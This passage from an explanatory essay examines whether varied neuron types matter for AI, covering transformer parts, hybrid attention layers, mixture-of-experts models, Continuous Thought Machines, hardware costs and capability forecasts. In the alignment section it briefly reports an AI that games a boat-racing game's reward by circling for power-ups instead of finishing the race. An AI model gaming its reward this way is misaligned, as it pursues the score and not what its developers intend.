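Wang and colleagues write that successful networks almost exclusively use one type of neuron, the point neuron. That describes many of the small networks above fairly well, but large language models contain several kinds of parts. Engineers chose most of them for speed or accuracy rather than to imitate brains, so these models are a separate test of whether mixtures help.

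### Inside one block

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with 314 billion parameters that has 53 blocks and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

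An attention layer contains many heads that work side by side. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of weighted sums. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(score j) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + …)

Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds up the tokens' values in these proportions.

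Most current models have gated feed-forward layers, in which each unit applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies the result by another:

y = f(w₁·x) × (w₂·x)

Before each layer, a normalisation step divides each number in a token's list by the list's root mean square, so (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13).

A block combines weighted sums, exponentials, multiplications and divisions. But each kind of part has many copies that all follow the same equation, and the model repeats nearly the same block from bottom to top.

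Some copies differ by design. Each attention layer in Motif 3 has 64 "signal" heads and 16 "noise" heads. The model subtracts a fraction of the noise heads' output from the signal heads' output to cancel attention that both give to irrelevant text. In test models with about 10 billion parameters, this design reached the same loss with 9.2% fewer training tokens than a common type of attention without noise heads. The design also gates the heads' output, so the split between signal and noise heads may not account for the whole reduction in tokens.

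### Fast and slow parts

Many language models have a built-in range of timescales. In rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, an attention head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds. With 64 pairs and the original settings, the fastest completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones can distinguish distant parts of a text.

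Another method, ALiBi, which Ofir Press and colleagues published in 2021, gives each head its own rate of decay. The head multiplies the distance to each earlier token by a fixed slope and subtracts the result from that token's score. In a layer of eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The first head therefore has a time constant of 2 tokens, and the last has one of 256 tokens. The time constant is the distance at which the earlier of two tokens with otherwise equal scores gets 37% as much weight as the later one.

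State-space models keep a memory that fades. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, multiplies each stored value by e^(−aΔ) at every token, giving it a time constant of 1/(aΔ) tokens. Before training, a is a whole number from 1 to 16 and the step size Δ is between 0.001 and 0.1, so the time constants range from less than one token to 1,000. Training adjusts both a and Δ, and Δ also changes with the input, like the internal clock in Yang and colleagues' spiking neuron.

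These models are heterogeneous in the strict sense, because copies of the same part have different built-in numbers. Engineers can also use differences in decay rate to save money. *DASC* (2026) describes a way to compress the memories of three language models according to how fast each part of the memory fades, which cut the average wait for the first token of an answer by 16% to 42%. The shorter wait does not show that varied decay rates improve the answers.

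### Layers of two kinds

The evidence for mixing whole layers is better. A full-attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A linear-attention layer keeps one matrix of fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer of the classic design needs 512 megabytes and one of their linear layers needs about 1 megabyte.

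The two kinds of layer have different strengths. Full attention can retrieve an exact detail from far back, while a small matrix soon runs out of room for details. But a linear layer can be better at tracking something that changes step by step. Merrill and colleagues' version updates its matrix S with each token's key k and value v:

S ← αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and the network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. A lower α makes the whole memory fade faster. With β at 0.5, the layer erases what it had stored under k, and with β close to 1, it reverses the sign of that content. Repeated reversals can record whether a count is odd or even, a kind of task that transformers handle poorly. Merrill and colleagues also proved that hybrids of the two kinds can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither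 kind can solve alone.

The developers of Kimi Linear tried several ratios of linear to full-attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the resulting perplexities on new text (lower is better):

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The best mixture beat pure attention by 2%. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) also tests purely linear models, and finds that the ratio of linear to full-attention layers hardly affects general language scores but strongly affects recall. On a recall test, purely linear models scored between 0.1 and 0.35 and a full-attention model scored about 0.42. Most hybrids with three linear layers per full-attention layer came close to 0.42 or exceeded it, while using much less memory than the full-attention model.

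In a larger test, Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a 6.8-billion-parameter model that trains at about the same speed. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. It scored lower on code after the main phase of training (17.1 against 19.6) but slightly higher after the next phase. On a retrieval test with 64,000-token documents, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9.

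This is a gain in quality for the same amount of computation. However, Olmo 3 was already a mixture. Three-quarters of its attention layers covered only a limited window of recent text, and Merrill and colleagues replaced those with linear layers. Their result therefore shows that linear layers complement full attention better than windowed layers do, but not that a mixture beats a uniform stack.

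Hybrid models, which mix linear-attention and full-attention layers, save the most time on long texts. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds to produce each new token, compared with 11.48 for a model that uses a compressed form of full attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids had lower loss than pure attention for the same training computation. Developers have not agreed on one ratio of linear to full-attention layers, and that paper's two models use four and seven linear layers per full-attention layer.

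### Experts that share one design

Many large models also divide each feed-forward layer into small networks called "experts", and only a few of them process any given token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them per token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

Unlike cell types, the experts are usually copies of one design. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the experts in Kimi K3. For each token, a router scores 896 experts and picks 16. Each expert has 3,584 inputs, 3,072 gated units and 3,584 outputs, or about 33 million weights, and all use the same nonlinear functions. They become different because they start with different random weights and the router sends them different tokens. This routing is gating of units of the same design, like the context-dependent gating that reduces forgetting. Its main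 benefit is that a model can store more without doing more computation per token.

Motif 3 goes further and gives each of the 384 experts in a layer its own activation function:

f(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + b

where the model also rescales each power of z by its root mean square. Every expert learns its own a₁, a₂, a₃ and b, which adds only about 78,000 parameters to the 314 billion. In the smaller test models, the experts' gate weights had a higher effective rank than with a standard activation function, meaning that they spread more evenly over independent directions. But effective rank does not measure how well a model performs. The test also did not include a version in which all the experts shared one polynomial, so the effect could come from a better function rather than from varied ones, as in Pei and colleagues' image networks.

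### Different jobs for identical units

Training also produces specialized parts from the same design. The best-known examples are induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head finds the token with that mark and copies the token to the prediction. Both heads follow the same equations and differ only in their weights.

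Individual feed-forward units specialise too. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies a small group of units in a model's later layers that handle arithmetic, whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. When the researchers replaced the activity of all the other units in those layers with each unit's average, the model kept nearly all of its arithmetic ability. Doing the same to the group quickly destroyed that ability, while doing it to a random group of equal size had little effect.

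*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes even more specialized units in a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. The test used 1,000 boards, each with two squares that had only one possible digit. Disabling the units for one square lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59, without harming the model's answer for the other square.

As with the XOR gates, training creates these divisions of labour without any built-in types.

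### Neurons with private weights

*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Tokyo company Sakana AI whose neurons are designed to differ. Each neuron in the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) has its own small network, which turns the neuron's recent inputs into its next output. If a neuron remembers 25 inputs and its network has 16 hidden units, that network adds 416 weights, ignoring biases. The CTM also makes its predictions from how pairs of neurons vary together over time, instead of from their current activity.

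The CTM did best on puzzles that require many steps. One task was to report, at every position in a sequence of 64 numbers, whether the count of −1s so far was odd or even. Some CTMs got every position right, while the best LSTM with the same number of parameters averaged 67%. The CTM and LSTM did about equally well in simple control and navigation tasks. On CIFAR-10 images, the CTM was more accurate than an LSTM of the same size. On ImageNet photographs, the CTM reached 72.5%, using a large convolutional network to process the images first. The standard ResNet50 in Dapello and colleagues' tests scored 75.6% by itself, though the test conditions differed.

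Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, later compared the CTM with ten other designs, including a successor that adds a long-term memory. These models were small, with 10 million parameters for the maze task and 1 million in the trained part of the photograph classifiers. The photographs came from a version of ImageNet with 100 categories:

| Model | Mazes solved (%) | Photographs recognised (%) |
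|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.7 | 89.7 |
| CTM | 37.4 | 89.4 |
| Successor with long-term memory | 61.6 | 89.7 |
| Successor with an LSTM in place of the CTM | 2.1 | 89.3 |

The maze scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the CTM and 35 for the successor. Still, the last row shows that the added memory did not help with mazes unless the model also kept the CTM's machinery, which includes both the private networks and the comparison of neurons over time. To isolate the effect of diversity, the researchers would have to give all the neurons one shared network and keep everything else the same.

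In spiking networks, varied time constants helped mainly when timing carried information. The lack of any gain on these photographs fits that pattern, but the CTM's lead on CIFAR-10 does not. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) found that the ImageNet version of the CTM shifts its attention across every image in much the same way. Giving each image another image's sequence of attention queries lowered accuracy only from 72.3% to 67.5%. The CTM can also learn a different decay rate for each pair of neurons, but on ImageNet these rates had almost no effect. Darlow and colleagues had not yet tried the CTM on language.

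### What a varied unit must repay

Computer hardware helps explain why uniform designs persist. AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which are fastest when they apply one operation to large blocks of numbers. A single matrix multiplication can compute the weighted sums of thousands of units for thousands of tokens.

Some kinds of variety fit this arrangement well. If units share an equation but have different time constants, the chip only has to load one more list of numbers. Different equations are harder, because the chip's processors work in groups that execute the same instruction at once. If half of a group needs one formula and half another, the group runs both in turn. Recurrence often adds the most computing time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, but a CTM has to finish each internal step before it starts the next. Darlow and colleagues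 found it about 2.4 times slower per pass than an LSTM, which is itself hard to run in parallel.

Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by writing specialized code. Motif 3 needed custom code to run its varied activation functions efficiently. *LeanK* (2025) removes the parts of keys that a trained model hardly uses, and the number of parts left varies from head to head. To benefit from this, the researchers had to group the heads by how many parts each had left and write new code for them. The memory for keys shrank by about 70%, but the model produced text only 1.2 times as fast as before.

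Hardware also makes varied experts less practical. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), experts of unequal size are a natural way to use more computation on difficult tokens, but they are harder to distribute among chips, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Wang and colleagues argue for neuronal diversity, but their software searches only for formulas that treat all of a unit's inputs alike, partly so that the calculations can run in parallel.

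A simple calculation shows how much a slower unit must give back. Suppose a varied network takes s times as long per token as a uniform one, but needs a fraction r fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Its training time is s × (1 − r) times that of the uniform network, so it breaks even when

r = 1 − 1/s

| Slowdown (s) | Saving in tokens needed to break even (r) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
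| 2.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 90% |

Motif 3's attention design saves 9.2% of tokens, so it is worthwhile only if it slows training by less than about 10%. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid saves 35%, which would have justified a slowdown of up to 1.5 times, but it was no slower. If the CTM's slowdown of 2.4 times also holds in training, it must learn from 58% fewer examples than an LSTM to train in the same time. In Regan and colleagues' test on photographs, it had no advantage to make up for being slower. It was more accurate than the LSTM on CIFAR-10, but higher final accuracy does not show how many fewer examples it needs. The LSTM hardly learns the maze task, so the extra time may well be worthwhile there.

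The calculation covers only training. Once a model is trained, having needed less data saves no more computation, but slower units still make every answer take longer, unless the varied network can also be smaller.

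## What does this imply for the growth of AI capabilities?

If diverse neurons gave brains an ability that uniform networks could never acquire, AI built on present designs would eventually stop improving, however much computing power developers used. If diversity only made learning more efficient, developers could copy it or do without it. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, and some think the brain's cell types mainly influence what an animal wants.

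### A missing ingredient

Fan and colleagues come close to arguing that diversity itself is what AI lacks. Most people who expect present designs to stall blame the lack of some other property of brains. Byrnes, for example, thinks language models will not scale to general intelligence. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, Byrnes expects AI researchers to converge on the brain's division into learning and steering subsystems, in which the learning subsystem constantly updates a model of the world. LeCun's proposals for general AI overlap substantially with this design.

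Byrnes notes that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, with little instruction and a brain that evolved long before cars. By his rough count, teaching computers to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. The human brain is also the only known example of such a general ability to learn, so anything it has that AI lacks is a plausible explanation for the difference.

That leaves many possible explanations, and the argument gives no reason to favor neuronal diversity over the others. Byrnes emphasizes the learning algorithm and its rewards. In the steering account, most cell types lie outside the part of the brain that learns.

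### A saving that scale can replace

The classic argument against copying such details is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better.

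A designer who picks a mixture of cell types by hand risks repeating those researchers' mistake. If training sets each unit's time constant instead, more data and computing power can improve the mixture. The bitter lesson therefore counts against copying the brain's cell types, but not against networks that learn to be diverse. It doesn't favour language models in particular, either. Byrnes counts Sutton among the researchers who expect the field to return to agents that learn by reinforcement.

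In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist also credits a simple, general method, arguing that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026).

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give some idea of how much design changes have contributed. They trained small language models with public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The recipes included new activation functions, but also new optimisers, normalisation and position encodings, so changes to the units account for only part of the 3.7-fold reduction.

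Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Their experiment also tested only designs that engineers had already adopted, so it does not show the limits of what an untried kind of unit could do.

### A source of goals

In the interview with Patel, Marblestone says he has a "personal hunch" that researchers have neglected the brain's cost functions. He also believes that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules. If most of the brain's cell types serve to produce rewards, their diversity affects a system's goals more directly than its capabilities.

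Chen and Macosko apply this idea to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They compare the growth of language models to that of the learning subsystem, since both improve mainly by getting bigger. Developers adjust a trained model's behaviour with rewards inferred from people's judgements, whereas evolution gave animals many drives that check one another. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may be hard because AI lacks as rich a set of objectives.

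Chen and Macosko give the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. A richer set of rewards might prevent some failures like this, but it wouldn't guarantee that. They compare the boat to people who eat refined sugar, despite their other drives.

Specialised rewards may affect what people can do as well as what they want, since Marblestone suspects that these rewards help people learn from little data. Recent AI models offer some evidence that training signals affect ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

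But reinforcement learning of this kind can use very simple rewards, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Engineers can also write varied rewards in code, without any new kind of neuron. So even if Marblestone is right, uniform units would not be the obstacle.

### Counting the brain's operations

Forecasters once had a more direct reason to care about the complexity of neurons. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. One method counts the signals that pass through synapses. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second at each and 10 operations per spike, the total is

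10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ operations per second

Carlsmith's range for this kind of signalling was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, published a summary that gives 10¹⁵ as more likely than not to be enough.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used such figures to forecast when AI would transform the world. One of Cotra's reference points, or "anchors", was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years).

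Suppose that dendrites and other mechanisms make each neuron equivalent to 100 times as many operations as the estimate assumed. The brain's rate rises to 10¹⁷ operations per second and the lifetime total to 10²⁶. The increase could be more than 100 times for the anchors to which Cotra gave more weight, which are based on training an artificial network of the brain's size. If a network 100 times as large also needs 100 times as many examples, training it takes 10,000 times as much computation.

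The delay this implies depends on how fast the available computation grows. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of 5 per year. At that rate, a 100-fold shift takes log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9 years. Better methods shorten the delay. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls about threefold per year. If budgets stopped growing and methods stopped improving, only better chips would help, and Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 per year.

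| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Delay for a 100-fold shift | Delay for a 10,000-fold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and methods | 15× | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Training compute | 5× | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Chips alone | 1.49× | 11.5 years | 23 years |

Brain-based anchors are less influential today, partly because developers have passed some of them. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs have since grown about 10,000-fold, to about 3 × 10²⁷. That is 30 times the lifetime total for a brain with the more complex neurons, so matching this total evidently does not by itself produce human-level AI.

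Many of the assumptions behind Cotra's forecast have held up, but the forecast itself has not. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits it with anticipating the current AI boom, but considers its central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. Cotra had already revised that date to 2040 by 2022.

Forecasters can now measure AI systems directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases its forecasts on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. If uniform units limit AI systems, these measurements already reflect the effects so far.

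### The record to December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

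The proof refutes the idea that uniform units bar a network from advanced reasoning, unless Claude's design differs radically from those of publicly described large models. Those models have several kinds of parts, far fewer than the brain's thousands of cell types. The proof is also part of wider progress. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. For models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points per year.

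Pretraining has not stalled either. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the annual fall went from about 2% to 14%.

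The cause of the acceleration is less clear. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of code was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but doubts this himself. The loss figures don't show what changed inside the models, so they cannot rule out a contribution from new kinds of unit.

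Models kept getting more capable during the earlier slow decline in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and Mowshowitz attributes most of OpenAI's progress between them to later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presents a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, and points out that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning.

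The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects progress to speed up further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

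They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of their methods extend recent trends. For example, researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027. Such methods cannot detect a barrier that has not yet begun to slow progress, so the forecasts are weaker evidence against such a barrier than what AI has already achieved.

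A need for huge amounts of data also matters least in mathematics and programming. A computer can check many answers automatically, so a model can practise on as many problems as developers can generate. Experience is much harder to obtain in robotics, laboratory science or an unusual job, so a learner that needs thousands of examples could still progress slowly.

Results from one test hint at such unevenness. Epoch AI checked four measures for the acceleration that came with reasoning models and found no acceleration in one of them. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused reinforcement learning on such conditions.

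Energy use and lifelong learning also remain open questions. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for 50 million brains. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because one data centre can serve millions of people, but energy can still limit how widely developers deploy AI. Several methods reduce forgetting, but Marblestone notes that no current AI learns fully continuously. Many researchers reply that a sufficiently large model may already contain enough knowledge that it doesn't need to learn continuously.

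### A head start or a faster climb

If developers did adopt diverse units, the effect on progress would depend on how the benefit changed with scale. Loss usually falls with training compute C roughly as

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α depend on the design. With an α of 0.05, doubling C reduces the removable part of the loss by 3.4%.

A constant-factor gain lowers A. If diverse units let a network reach any given loss with half the computation, they would give a developer a one-time lead of about five months at the current growth rate of training compute. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid, which needed 35% fewer tokens, would give a lead of about three months.

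An improvement in the exponent α is worth more every year. Suppose that a diverse design is no better than a uniform one in a small test run, but raises α from 0.05 to 0.06. In a run R times as large as the test, the uniform design then needs R^0.2 times as much computation to match it:

| Size of run relative to the test | Saving from halving the computation | Saving from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
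| 1 | 2× | None |
| 100 | 2× | 2.5× |
| 10,000 | 2× | 6.3× |
| 100,000,000 | 2× | 40× |

The last figure is equivalent to about 2.3 years of growth in training compute. Progress would also be faster from then on, because a fivefold increase in computation would have the same effect as a 6.9-fold increase would otherwise.

Most known improvements are constant-factor gains. Joel Hestness and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that better models shifted the error without changing the scaling exponent. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), measured different exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so a change of design can affect the exponent. These two designs differ mainly in how the network reaches earlier information, not in its individual units.

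Most experiments on varied units have used small networks in too narrow a range of sizes to estimate a scaling exponent. In Safaai and colleagues' image tests, the advantage of dendritic trees shrank as the number of neurons grew. A better exponent would have made that advantage grow.

### Could AI find better units?

An automatic search has already improved the units in language models. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a program generate and test many formulas for a unit's output. The best, called Swish, multiplies the unit's weighted sum by an S-shaped function of that sum, and many large models now use a gated version. The program tried each formula throughout a network, so it could find a better uniform unit but not a useful mixture of different units.

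AI agents can search more widely because they can write entirely new designs and the specialised code that makes those designs run quickly on chips. They also give researchers more time to try ideas. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic, where contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with contributions from AI, could come as early as 2027.

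However, success on small problems may not carry over. METR (2026) cautions that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems in training AI without being able to improve leading developers' highly optimised algorithms. Large tests also require a lot of computation. One per cent of the computation in a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations is enough for 3 million tests at 10¹⁹ operations, the top of Patel and Han's range, but only 30 at 10²⁴. A search that ranked designs by the small tests would discard the one in the table above, because its better exponent gives no advantage at that scale.

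AI-run search therefore makes it more likely that someone will discover a useful form of diversity, especially one that already helps in small networks. The designs it finds will depend on the measure used to select them. Selecting by pretraining loss does not favor units for saving energy or preserving previously learned skills, so researchers who want those benefits would have to test for them directly.
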